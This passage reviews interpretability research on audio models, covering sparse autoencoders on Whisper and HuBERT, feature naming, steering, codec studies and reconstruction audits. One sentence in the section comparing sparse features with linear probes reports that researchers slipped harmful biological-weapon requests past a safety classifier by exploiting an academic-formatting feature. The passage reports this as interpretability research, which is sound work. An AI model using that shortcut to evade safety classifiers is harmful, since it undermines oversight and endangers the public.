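Each column of **W**_d is one learned direction, and each entry of **z** is the strength of the corresponding direction in the current frame. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖². Since **z** has more entries than **x**, the autoencoder could copy **x** through and learn nothing. To prevent this, the function σ or an extra term in the training loss must keep most entries of **z** at zero.

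The older method adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths. This penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small, which *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026), a study of music models, calls shrinkage. If a single direction of length 1 has true strength a, the autoencoder chooses the strength z that minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8.

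The top-k rule avoids the penalty by keeping the k largest entries of **z** and setting the others to zero. In the example, let the encoder use the three directions as its weights, with no offsets and k = 1. A siren of strength 2 gives **x** = (−1, 1.73). The encoder's scores are −1 for laughter, 2 for the siren and −1 for birdsong. The rule keeps only the siren's score, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original vector. A single sparse feature therefore describes the activity of both units.

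Two sounds at once are harder to encode accurately. Laughter and a siren, each of strength 2, add up to (1, 1.73), and the scores are 1, 1 and −2. With k = 2, the autoencoder picks the right features but gives each of them half its true strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this, but a siren alone would then come out at twice its true strength, so a trained autoencoder has to compromise.

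### AudioSAE on Whisper and HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on every encoder layer of a small Whisper and the smaller HuBERT. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, eight times the 768 numbers in the models' vectors. They set k to 50, so fewer than 1% of the features were active on average. They applied this limit to a whole batch of frames at once. For a recording of n frames, they kept the 50 × n largest values, so a complicated frame could use more than 50 features and a quiet one fewer.

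Each autoencoder processed just under 2,800 hours of audio, of which about 40% was speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. A dictionary (the full set of learned directions) 32 times the size of the vectors rebuilt the activations about as well as a smaller one, so the smaller one was kept.

#### Do the same features come back?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which are set by a seed. If a second training run with a different seed finds entirely different features, then the first set reflects the seed as much as it reflects HuBERT. To compare two features, Aparin and colleagues divided the number of frames on which both were active by the number on which at least one was, and counted the features as matching if the result was above 0.5. Two features with 1,000 active frames each would need to share at least 667. Chance matches are unlikely, because two unrelated features that are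 each active on 0.8% of frames would score about 0.004.

The abstract says that over 50% of features remain consistent across seeds. The counts for HuBERT support this only in the later layers:

| HuBERT layer | Matching features on speech | Share of 6,144, speech | Share, environmental sounds | Share, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
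| 10 | 4,295 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

Dead features, which never become active after training and so can't match anything, could make these shares look too low. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) found none among 4,096 features in a speech synthesiser, but AudioSAE had some. Aparin and colleagues report that the number of active features stayed at least twice the size of the model's own vectors, or 1,536. Even if only 1,536 were active, only 27% of layer 1's features would match. At layers 4 and 7, excluding dead features could raise the share above half. A feature for drums may also stay inactive in a speech test without being dead, which is one reason to read the columns together.

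For Whisper, they compared the finished dictionary only with a copy saved halfway through the same training run. This shows how much the features changed in the second half of training, but not whether a run with a different random start would produce the same features. Matches between HuBERT and Whisper were rare. On speech, between 50 and 180 HuBERT features had a counterpart in the same layer of Whisper.

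#### Erasing a vowel

If one feature encoded one factor, removing that feature should remove the factor. Aparin and colleagues tested this on HuBERT's last layer with recordings of five speakers saying the letters of the alphabet. They ranked the features by how well each separated "A" from the other vowels, removed them in that order, and retrained a logistic regression classifier after each removal.

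Removing 1,152 features, about 19%, almost entirely erased "A". The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features were gone. The abstract's figure of "19–27%" combines these two results. The gap between them shows some separation between "A" and the other vowels, but more than a thousand features carried usable information about that one letter name.

In the reverse test, they started with no features and added the best ones first. One or two were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. So a single feature can be a good detector for "A" while hundreds of others also carry some information about it. Similarly, gender remained readable in BERT after researchers deleted the direction that a probe had found. The name "A feature" would then correctly describe when the feature is active, but it would be wrong if taken to mean that HuBERT represents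 the vowel only there.

The 19% figure also depends on the classifier. With a penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 features (roughly 3% to 6%) was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger figure because a penalised classifier may miss information that is still present, but they note that the unpenalised classifier had more features than training examples and was numerically unstable. The true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

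They found similar redundancy for accent and emotion, where removing the information took about 2,000 features.

#### Steering Whisper

The hallucination experiment tests whether Whisper uses what the features encode. Aparin and colleagues took recordings without speech and trained a classifier to predict from the sparse features when Whisper would wrongly detect speech. They chose the 100 features with the largest weights, then subtracted a fixed amount α from those associated with false detections and added α to those associated with their absence. They decoded the modified **z** back into an activation vector and ran the rest of Whisper on it.

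The table gives, for three collections of sounds, the share of non-speech clips to which Whisper assigned a "no speech" probability below 0.5. The last column is a check on ordinary read speech.

| Change to Whisper | Musan | FSD50K | WHAM | Words wrong, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 26% | 51% | 5.1% |
| Activations rebuilt, no steering | 31% | 24% | 36% | 5.2% |
| Plain steering vector, α = 3 | 20% | 15% | 32% | 5.3% |
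| 1 sparse feature, α = 3 | 31% | 24% | 47% | 5.2% |
| 10 sparse features, α = 3 | 19% | 14% | 24% | 5.4% |
| 100 sparse features, α = 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |

The average fell from 37% to about 12%, which is the 70% reduction in the abstract. Steering accounts for only part of this, because passing the activations through the autoencoder without any edit already lowered the WHAM figure by 15 percentage points. Aparin and colleagues could not explain that drop. Compared with the unedited pass, steering reduced the average from 30% to 12%, or by about 60%. They had selected the 100 features on FSD50K, so the reduction on the other two collections shows that the effect carries over to new sounds.

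The plain steering vector, which needs no autoencoder, is the difference between Whisper's average activations on clips with and without a false detection. It reduced false detections less than steering with sparse features did, but it also raised the word error rate less. It was tested only up to α = 3, and stronger steering might have closed part of the gap. Steering 100 sparse features at α = 3 nearly eliminated false detections but made Whisper useless, with a word error rate of 98.4%.

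This is good evidence that Whisper uses something in those 100 directions when it estimates whether a clip contains speech. Changing the single best feature did almost nothing, so the result is not evidence for a "hallucination feature". The test also measured Whisper's speech estimate rather than counting the false sentences it wrote.

#### Comparison with brain recordings

Aparin and colleagues also compared the features with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp. They used existing recordings of 19 people who each listened to 15 minutes of audiobooks. From each model they drew 1,000 features that were active at least once a second on average, and for each they fitted a curve that predicts the voltage at one electrode from the feature's recent activity. They used six minutes of data to choose the time lags with the strongest effects, then tested those lags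 on the other nine minutes.

After correction for the number of tests, about 1.5% of the HuBERT features and 1% of the Whisper features were significantly related to the EEG. These roughly 25 features are unlikely to be due to chance, but we can learn little from them about how the brain represents speech. Many responded to particular vowels, which are the loud parts of syllables, and the EEG also follows changes in loudness. Testing whether the features predict the EEG better than loudness does, or better than HuBERT's ordinary units, would show whether the autoencoder found anything specific to the brain's response.

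### Giving a feature a name

The most direct way to name a feature is to listen to the clips that activate it most. The choice of clips matters more for sound than for pictures, because a single frame is too short to recognise. *AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks clips by the feature's mean activation times the share of time steps on which it is active. If the feature reaches 10 on one step in ten of a clip and is inactive otherwise, its mean is 1, the same as in a clip where it stays at 1 throughout, but the first clip scores 0.1 and the second scores 1. This favours sounds that fill the clip, such as rain, and would rank a single hand clap low.

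Even when well chosen, the clips that most activate a feature show only its strongest responses. A feature may respond strongly to screams and weakly to every high-pitched voice, and a listener who heard only the screams would name it too narrowly.

Matching features to existing labels is more systematic. For each label, Aparin and colleagues searched for a feature and a threshold that separated the labelled clips from the rest. One feature in layer 4 of HuBERT detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. They also found features for laughter, sighs and sneezes, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds. The F1 score is biased upward, because they picked the best of thousands of features and many thresholds using the same clips they used to compute the score.

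The same team used a looser rule to name features, giving a feature a phone's name if that phone accounted for more than half of the feature's active frames. They counted a test frame as correct if at least one of its active features had the right name, and reported 92% of frames correct for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This standard is lenient because each frame has about 50 active features. If all 50 had random names drawn from 40 phones, at least one would be right 72% of the time.

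Averaging spectrograms can help identify what a feature responds to without labels. Aparin and colleagues cut out one second of sound around each frame where a feature was active, then averaged the spectrograms. For one feature in HuBERT's layer 11, the energy came after the centre, and they concluded that it marks the beginning of speech. For another, the energy came before the centre, and they concluded that it marks the end. The method suits patterns with a fixed position in time and frequency. A feature for laughter would give a blur, because laughs differ in pitch and rhythm.

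Captions can name such a feature. Aparin and colleagues joined the active frames into two-second pieces for captioning, and the condensed captions gave names missing from the labels, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". But a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" was captioned "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mostly on music and environmental sounds, so it could not describe phonetic detail. Joining separate frames also creates sounds that do not occur in the original recordings.

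#### Audio Network Dissection

Captioning predates the use of sparse autoencoders on audio. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) applied it to the ordinary units of sound classifiers in *AND* (Audio Network Dissection). They captioned every clip in a collection, then had a language model summarise the captions of the clips that activated a unit most and, separately, those of the clips that activated it least. They then deleted any statement that appeared in both summaries. If every recording in the collection is clear, for example, "clear sound" doesn't help explain what activates the unit.

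The researchers first tested the names on units whose correct names were known. Each unit in a classifier's last layer stands for one class, such as "rooster" or "rain". Their best method, which compared a unit's activity with the captions of all the clips, correctly named all 50 output units in a classifier called AST. It correctly named 76% in a second classifier and 58% in a version of the second classifier whose lower layers had never learned the classes. This is a sound check of the method, but output units are the easiest case because each is trained to represent a single class. For 120 units in AST's middle layers, the researchers rated the summaries themselves and gave them 3.49 out of 5.

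They also removed every unit whose description contained a given class name, about 2,800 units on average in AST. The classifier's raw score fell by 10.7 for the named class and by 6.8 for the others. Removing 3,000 random units lowered both scores by about 13.5. The units selected by name therefore mattered somewhat more for the named sound, though far from exclusively. This difference disappeared when the names came from a fixed list of classes.

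#### Testing a name

Faisal and colleagues combined captions with a sparse autoencoder on Qwen2-Audio. Experts rated 50 names against the clips that had produced them, giving an average of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names produced the same way from ordinary units. When the researchers compared the names with the labels of a separate sound collection, the F1 score was 0.60 for sparse features and 0.08 for ordinary units. Using random clips instead of the top ones lowered the sparse features' score to 0.15, so both the autoencoder and the choice of clips contributed. The researchers also changed features whose names suggested an emotion. Raising features linked to happiness changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "happy" in 75% of cases, compared with 13% for ordinary units.

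The expert rating shows that a name fits four clips, but it doesn't show that the feature responds to other sounds of that kind or stays inactive for everything else. Testing that requires new recordings. Suppose a feature's proposed name is "laughter". A researcher collects 100 new laughs and 100 sounds that resemble laughter, such as coughing, sobbing and applause, and fixes the activation threshold in advance. If the feature is active on 80 of the laughs and 40 of the other sounds, it finds 80% of the laughs, and 67% of its detections are right. If 35 of the 40 false detections are sobs, "repeated bursts of voice" is a better name, and the researcher can test it on another set of recordings.

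The score depends on the mix of test sounds. If only one clip in a hundred contained a laugh and the others were all as difficult as these, only 2% of the feature's detections would be correct. A reported F1 score for a name therefore means little without a description of the test sounds that should not activate the feature.

### Music and codecs

Music models suit this method because their training data contain regularities that few datasets label. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) reports some features that match established musical concepts and others that match patterns with no obvious name. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* criticizes such work for treating each feature separately and missing the relations between them. For example, features for the twelve notes of the chromatic scale would appear unrelated, although each note is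 one semitone from the next.

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) examined the compressed representations that audio generators work with. They used about 31 hours of singing, drums, guitar, piano and chorales, and three compression models: EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the one inside DiffRhythm, which generates songs from text. They trained sparse autoencoders with the older penalty, then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the sparse features. They divided pitch into 66 classes, and loudness and timbre into 20 each. They measured timbre by the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by their strength.

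Pitch was the easiest to predict, with accuracies between 75% and 87%. Accuracy for loudness was 56% to 63% with EnCodec and 17% to 49% with the other two. For timbre, it was between 17% and 46% for all three. Without results from the same probes on the original vectors, it isn't clear whether the sparse features made any of these properties easier to find.

Paek and colleagues also tracked pitch, timbre and loudness as DiffRhythm turned noise into music over 32 steps. On average across 500 text prompts, pitch settled around step 21, followed by timbre, while loudness was still changing at the end. They interpret this as a sign that the model fixes notes before details. But the autoencoder and the probes were both trained on finished audio, so they are less reliable on the noisy vectors from intermediate steps.

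#### Accent, age and gender

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much accent information survives when only a few features are active. They averaged each recording's frames, trained top-k autoencoders for four codecs, and compared an American-versus-British accent classifier that used the sparse features with one that used the original averaged vector.

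Every codec lost accuracy at the strictest setting, where k was 5% of the size of the original vector. F1 fell by 16 to 20 points for EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second and by 3 to 10 points for the other three, depending on the size of the dictionary. With k at 25% or more, the loss shrank towards zero.

They then split the sparse features into two parts. The first recorded which features were active but not how strongly, and the second listed the activation strengths in sorted order without identifying the features. In Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, two codecs that learn partly from the representations of speech models, the first part preserved more information about accent. In the codec DAC, the sorted strengths alone worked about as well as the complete features. Wang and colleagues conclude that DAC encodes accent mainly in activation strength. This is a problem for naming accent features in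 DAC, because the classifier did well without information about which features were active. Differences in recording quality might explain the DAC result. The accent data came from 11 collections, and if British and American speakers were mostly in different collections, a general difference in activation strength could separate them.

In a second paper under the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed the features and used automatic classifiers to measure the effect. For each trait, they selected the 30 features that were relatively more active in one group of speakers and the 30 that were relatively more active in the other. In frames where these features were active, they set the first group's to −α and the second group's to +α, then produced speech with the codec's decoder.

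Changing female voices to male worked in all five codecs, but changing male voices to female worked less well in DAC and EnCodec. The edits lowered the classifier's predicted age for older speakers in every codec, but making young speakers sound old mostly failed. The largest effect raised young speakers' average predicted age to 52, while the real older speakers were over 60. Editing random features in Mimi had smaller effects, so the selection did find relevant features. But the edits also generally raised the word error rate, so the chosen features carried information beyond the trait. The researchers also chose the features using the labels of the test recordings, so the results don't show how well the same features would work for new speakers.

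#### Is EnCodec sparse?

Aparin and colleagues dropped EnCodec because its features were not sparse enough, while Paek and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both decomposed it. The groups disagree mostly about what counts as success. Aparin and colleagues counted the features that ever became active. For EnCodec, they found about as many as there were values in the original vector, so the larger dictionary gave them no benefit.

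Paek and colleagues measured sparsity as the share of features at zero, which ranged from 55% to 95% for EnCodec. Their sparsest EnCodec dictionary had 16,384 features, so even at 95% sparsity it used about 820 active features to describe a 128-dimensional vector. HuBERT's autoencoder used about 50 to describe 768 dimensions. Wang and colleagues used the top-k rule, which forces any representation to be sparse. The drawbacks were the large loss of accent information and very uneven use of the dictionary.

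The teams also used different vectors. Aparin and colleagues took the encoder's output, whereas Wang and colleagues first used the quantised version averaged over a whole recording. Even so, all three results fit the conclusion that a sparse autoencoder can rebuild EnCodec's vectors, but not well from a handful of features. That is plausible for a codec that packs every audible detail into 128 numbers. In line with this, EnCodec lost only 7 to 10 points of accent F1 at 1.5 kilobits per second, where it stores less detail.

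### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease affects the muscles used in speaking, and a classifier can detect it from recordings in ways a doctor could not fully explain. In *From Black Box to Biomarker*, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find out what such a classifier responds to. They recorded 208 patients and 52 healthy people describing a picture. Their classifier passed each recording through a small Whisper encoder with frozen weights, averaged the resulting frames weighted by learned importance, and predicted the disease from that average. On a balanced test set of 32 speakers, its median F1 score was 81%, compared with 66% for a classifier given standard voice measurements.

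With so few speakers, a dictionary of thousands of features would have been hard to train. Plantinga and colleagues placed the autoencoder after the averaging step, so that each recording gave one vector, and used only 64 features. They also split the encoder in two. One part computes a feature's value, which may be negative, and the other computes a mask between 0 and 1 that switches it on or off:

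**z** = (**W**ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ) ⊙ σ(τ(**W**ₘ**x** + **b**ₘ))

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ sets how sharply the mask switches. The sparsity penalty applies to the mask alone, so it doesn't shrink the values. Replacing the classifier's vectors with the rebuilt ones lowered its F1 score by less than two points.

They named the 64 features by correlating each with 33 known properties of the speaker and recording. Feature 61 rose with spectral flux, a measure of how quickly the spectrum changes, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Feature 26 rose with spectral flatness, which is high for noisy or breathy sound, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The classifier tended to predict Parkinson's when flux was lower and flatness was higher, which matches the flat, breathy speech of many patients. Another feature tracked whether the recording was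 in English or French, but it was only weakly related to the prediction. The classifier gave most weight to quiet stretches, including pauses and weak speech.

The two main features are less separate than their names suggest. Their rank correlations with the prediction were −0.94 and 0.98, which implies a correlation of −0.85 or stronger between features 61 and 26. The autoencoder may have found two versions of the classifier's overall score rather than two symptoms.

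Flux can't be the whole explanation either, since the standard voice measurements included it and predicted the disease much less well. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that Whisper may be better at finding the relevant moments, or may use properties of language that the measurements don't capture. They did not test whether changing feature 61 changed the prediction, so it is still unknown whether the classifier uses flux.

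They also compared the results with brain scans. Both spectral flux and feature 61 correlated with the volume of the putamen, a region involved in controlling movement, but not with the volumes of three neighbouring regions. That supports flux as a measure worth studying in patients. The autoencoder was useful for finding this measure, but it isn't needed to compute flux from a recording.

### Are sparse features better than a linear probe?

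A sparse autoencoder may not help to detect a known factor. Aparin and colleagues cite work on language models by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found no advantage for sparse features over linear probes in several classification tasks. Similarly, in the accent study on audio, most of the sparse features did no better than the original vectors, and many did worse. This is expected, because a top-k autoencoder discards information and is trained without the labels. In AudioSAE, however, classifiers did about as well on the rebuilt activations as on the originals, and somewhat better for emotion.

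One reply is that detection is the wrong test for sparse autoencoders. *Position* (2025) makes this argument under the subtitle "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns". A probe for birdsong needs recordings labelled as birdsong, whereas AudioSAE found a feature first and then named it "birds chirping".

Sparse features can also help explain why a classifier works. Aparin and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a classifier on sparse features to recognise requests about biological weapons. The classifier treated a feature for academic formatting as a sign that a request was harmless, and the researchers exploited this to get harmful requests past it. A probe with 768 unnamed weights could rely on the same shortcut, but nobody could tell by looking at the weights.

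Both replies depend on the features being named correctly and coming from the network rather than from the sound itself. As with probes, running the same procedure on spectrograms and on a copy of Whisper with random weights would show which features depend on what Whisper learned.

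## Reconstructing sound from a representation

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe a representation in scores and names. Reconstruction turns it back into sound that a person can compare with the original recording by ear. However, an encoder can give many different sounds the same representation. If a classifier produces identical numbers for a song played at two volumes, no reconstruction method can recover the volume from those numbers.

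Some researchers reconstruct sound by training a conditional generator on pairs of representations and recordings, so that it learns which sounds usually go with which representations. Others start from noise and, without training a generator, adjust the waveform until the encoder's activations match those of a chosen recording. The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same encoder, because a trained generator produces sounds similar to its training data, while the adjusted noise can end up as any waveform that gives matching activations.

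### Resynthesising the layers of a speech recogniser

In *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) trained a separate decoder for each layer they studied in two types of speech recogniser. Each decoder was a small network that turned a layer's frames into a mel spectrogram, which a standard algorithm then converted into a waveform. One type of recogniser had four convolutional layers followed by five recurrent ones. The recognisers were trained on only 100 hours of read English and got between 22% and 31% of test words wrong, so they were weak by today's standards.

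The decoder received one frame at a time, so it could not combine information across frames. If a layer had lost the speaker's voice in most frames but kept it in a few, a decoder with access to the whole utterance could take the voice from those few and apply it throughout, and a listener would wrongly conclude that every frame preserves it. Such a decoder could also fill in a missing consonant from the surrounding word. The restriction applies only to the decoder, but a frame from a recurrent layer may already contain information from the rest of the utterance.

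Li and colleagues trained the decoders to minimise the absolute difference between the original and reconstructed spectrograms, which determines how missing information sounds. If a layer's representation doesn't determine the value of a frequency band, the decoder minimises its average error by outputting the median of the possible values. So when a layer preserves the vowel but not the speaker's identity, the decoder produces roughly the median spectrum of that vowel over all the training speakers, and every speaker is reconstructed with the same blurred voice.

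This happened in the deeper layers. To measure it, Li and colleagues gave pairs of reconstructions to a speaker verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They report its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where it accepts pairs from different speakers as often as it rejects pairs from the same speaker. Guessing gives 50%, and the original recordings gave 3.3%. The table compares a recogniser trained on clean speech with one trained on speech with added noise. At 0 dB, the noise in the test recordings is as strong as the speech.

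| Layer | Clean input, clean-trained | Clean input, noise-trained | 0 dB input, clean-trained | 0 dB input, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Convolutional 4 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Recurrent 1 | 16.2% | 16.5% | 37.7% | 31.5% |
| Recurrent 3 | 32.9% | 30.0% | 44.6% | 34.9% |
| Recurrent 5 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 46.2% |

The convolutional layers hardly affected the speaker's voice, but the recurrent layers removed nearly all of it. In a small listening test, subjects heard two speakers and were then asked which of them had spoken a third reconstruction. Most answered correctly up to the first recurrent layer, after which errors rose sharply.

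The noise also faded in deeper layers. In the noise-trained recogniser, adding noise raised the error rate by 19 percentage points at the first convolutional layer but by only 5 at the third recurrent layer. In the clean-trained recogniser, it raised the rate by 12 points at the third recurrent layer. Part of the narrowing occurs because an error rate that is already high has less room to rise, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two recognisers. In one example with piano music behind the speech, the decoder for the noise-trained recogniser's first recurrent layer did not reproduce the piano, although its training target had included it.

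In a demonstration, the University of Maryland reports the same trend in Jasper, another speech recogniser. Sounds made from its shallow layers preserve a speaker's pitch, but those made from its deep layers do not.

The reconstructions don't show whether the speaker information was gone or the small decoder failed to recover it. The verification system was trained on natural speech, so blurred speech could also have caused errors for reasons unrelated to the speaker. If a layer keeps the speaker's gender mainly in its first and last frames, as Krishnan and colleagues found in some recognisers, a one-frame decoder would make the words sound genderless. A speaker probe on all the frames of each layer would have distinguished these possibilities.

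### Many samples from one representation

A decoder like this produces one output per frame, and blurs it when several outputs are possible. A generator with a random input can produce a different sharp output each time. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) uses such a generator to study image encoders. It trains a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, to produce pictures from an encoder's vector of 2,048 numbers, then generates many pictures from the same vector. The features that stay the same across these pictures are the ones the vector encodes.

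The encoders had learned, without labels, to produce similar vectors for altered versions of one picture, for example with different cropping or colours. Pictures generated from the resulting representation kept the size of the object, the background's colours and whether the original was in colour or black and white, although researchers had often assumed that the representation ignores such changes. Only the small extra network that sits on top during training, which engineers usually discard afterwards, had become insensitive to these changes. Pictures generated from its output kept the general subject and varied in most other respects.

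A generator could produce beautiful pictures that have little to do with the representation, so Bordes and colleagues also checked that the generated pictures matched their input. They ran the pictures back through the encoder and ranked the validation pictures by how close their vectors were to the resulting vectors. For two encoders, the picture that had supplied the input had an average rank of 1.00 and 1.01.

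The same procedure would work for music. If 20 reconstructions from one representation all have the same tempo but different melodies, the representation seems to encode tempo and not melody. The first half of that inference needs care, because a generator trained only on dance music at 120 beats a minute would produce that tempo from any input. A property counts as encoded only if it stays constant within one representation and differs between representations:

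share encoded = 1 − (average variance within one representation) / (variance over all samples)

Suppose the tempo of all the generated clips has a standard deviation of 25 beats a minute, and the tempo of clips from the same representation has a standard deviation of 10. The representation then accounts for 1 − 100/625, or 84%, of the variance in tempo. For the generator that always produces 120 beats a minute, both variances are zero and the share is undefined, as it should be, because a constant tempo provides no evidence about the encoder.

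The representation may still encode a property that varies between generated samples, because the generator can ignore part of its input.

### An audit of four audio encoders

Researchers now also use reconstruction to compare encoders. In *From HEAR to GEAR*, Lostanlen, Yan and Yang (2022) proposed evaluating audio representations generatively, and a benchmark from Google Research includes a task that scores how faithfully the original waveform can be restored. Glytsos and McFee (2026) made the most careful comparison for music in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, where they asked how much of a particular recording survives in encoders trained for very different purposes.

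#### The decoder

Glytsos and McFee started all their decoders as copies of Stable Audio Open, a generator that makes music and sound effects from text descriptions. Its autoencoder, which stays fixed, compresses five seconds of stereo sound into latent variables, about 108 time steps of 64 numbers each, and can turn them back into a waveform. A diffusion model with 24 Transformer layers generates the latent variables. Glytsos and McFee removed the text input and fed in the representation from a frozen encoder, passing each vector through a learned linear layer that outputs 768 numbers.

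In training, they took the latent variables **z**₀ of a real clip and mixed them with random noise **ε**:

**z** = α**z**₀ + σ**ε**, with α² + σ² = 1

The model received the mixture **z**, the noise level and the representation **e** of the same clip. Its task was to predict

**v** = α**ε** − σ**z**₀

with the smallest possible squared error. From the correct **v** one can compute the clean clip, because α**z** − σ**v** = **z**₀. When σ is close to 0, the mixture is nearly clean and the representation adds little. When σ is 1, the mixture is pure noise and **v** equals −**z**₀, so the model has to predict the clip from the representation alone. The prediction with the smallest expected error is then the average of all the clips that fit the representation. Generation starts at that end and takes 150 steps. Each step settles a little more of the detail, so the result is one particular clip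 and not a blurred average.

Training each version of the decoder took about 36 hours on four graphics processors. To make training easier, Glytsos and McFee limited each moment of the output to representation vectors within one second of it. This limit resembles the one-frame rule in the earlier work on recognisers but has a different purpose. The Transformer can still use one part of the clip to fill in another, as intended.

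#### The encoders and the music

The four encoders were the codec EnCodec, the audio-caption model CLAP and two sound classifiers, the older VGGish and the more recent ConvNeXt. Glytsos and McFee used CLAP in two ways, with one vector for the whole five seconds or one for each second. ConvNeXt's last layer has seven frequency positions at each time step, which they either averaged or kept side by side.

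The recordings came from the Million Song Dataset, with 219,810 tracks for training and 26,367 for testing. No artist appeared in both sets. Because Stable Audio Open was trained on instrumental music, the researchers first removed the vocals with a separation program. The results therefore don't cover singing.

They measured success in several ways:

- Spectral distance compares spectrograms of the source and the reconstruction, computed with several window lengths. Lower is better.
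- Latent similarity is the cosine similarity between the two in the autoencoder's latent variables.
- For retrieval, they ranked all 26,367 test clips by latent similarity to a reconstruction and checked whether its true source came first or in the top ten.
- For tag overlap, a separate music tagger chose ten tags for the source and ten for the reconstruction, and they counted the share in common.

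| Representation | Numbers per clip | Spectral distance | Latent similarity | Source ranked first | Source in top ten | Tag overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 768–896 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.733 |
| CLAP, one vector | 512 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.751 |
| CLAP, one per second | 2,560 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 0.771 |
| ConvNeXt, averaged | about 12,700 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 9.4% | 20.1% | 0.799 |
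| ConvNeXt, not averaged | about 88,700 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 35.2% | 53.9% | 0.812 |
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 0.847 |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 96,000 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 100% | 100% | 0.909 |

Random guessing would put the right source first in 0.004% of cases. Even VGGish reached 0.4%, about a hundred times better, so its few hundred numbers preserve something specific to the recording. Reconstructions from VGGish or CLAP tend to resemble the source in instruments and overall sound, but have the wrong notes or timing.

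The encoders' ranking fits their training objectives. A classifier can discard detail that doesn't affect the label, whereas a codec has to keep it. But the encoders also differ in architecture and training data, so Glytsos and McFee put more weight on comparisons within one encoder. Keeping ConvNeXt's seven frequency positions separate, instead of averaging them, raised the share of sources ranked first from 9.4% to 35.2%. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the averaging had removed much of what identifies a recording. The Transformer also received only 768 numbers per time step in both cases, so a learned mixture of the seven positions evidently kept far more than a plain average did.

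One reason to run such an audit is that organisations sometimes share representations in place of recordings they can't release for licensing or privacy reasons. The retrieval score only indirectly measures the risk that a representation will reveal the recording. Someone who has all the candidate recordings can identify the source without a decoder, by running the candidates through the encoder and comparing the results with the shared representation. The larger concern is that someone who has only the representation could reconstruct something close to the original.

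### What the generator adds and what it misses

A trained generator supplies whatever the representation leaves out. Let p(x) be the probability of a sound x in the training data. If the encoder always gives the same sound the same representation **e**, an ideal generator produces x with probability

p(x | **e**) = p(x) / p(**e**)

when x has the representation **e**, and never otherwise. Here p(**e**) is the total probability of all the sounds that share **e**. The generator therefore chooses among the compatible sounds in proportion to how common they are. These learned expectations about likely sounds are its prior. If the representation shows only that a clip contains a drum kit and a distorted guitar, the generator will add a bass line, because rock recordings usually have one. A listener can't tell that the bass came from the prior.

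Sound quality is poor evidence about an encoder, because a good generator could produce convincing music even if the encoder output the same number for every recording. A reconstruction is evidence about the encoder only to the extent that it matches its source more closely than unrelated recordings match each other. Glytsos and McFee measured this baseline for latent similarity using 200,000 random pairs of different test clips. Most reconstructions were closer to their source than the paired clips were to each other. For retrieval, the baseline can be calculated from the number of clips.

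They give no such baseline for tag overlap, which makes the scores hard to interpret. VGGish scored 0.733, compared with 0.909 for EnCodec's own decoder, but some music tags are much more common than others. If five tags appeared in the top ten of nearly every instrumental track, unrelated tracks would already score 0.5 or more. The decoder had also trained on music from the same dataset, so its prior favours sounds with that dataset's common tags. Comparing each track's tags with those of audio decoded from another track's representation would show how much of the 0.733 comes from the encoder. The increase from VGGish to EnCodec is more informative than any single score, because all the decoders started from the same prior.

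A failed reconstruction is also ambiguous, because the representation may contain information that the decoder doesn't recover. EnCodec's own decoder restored every test clip well enough for retrieval, whereas with the shared decoder the right source ranked first for 89.4% of clips. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the shared decoder didn't receive a loudness value that EnCodec normally passes on. Widening the search from the first place to the top ten added only 1.9 percentage points, so when the shared decoder failed, the right source usually ranked below the top ten. Latent similarity was also far lower with the shared decoder, at 0.47 against 0.89 for EnCodec's own.

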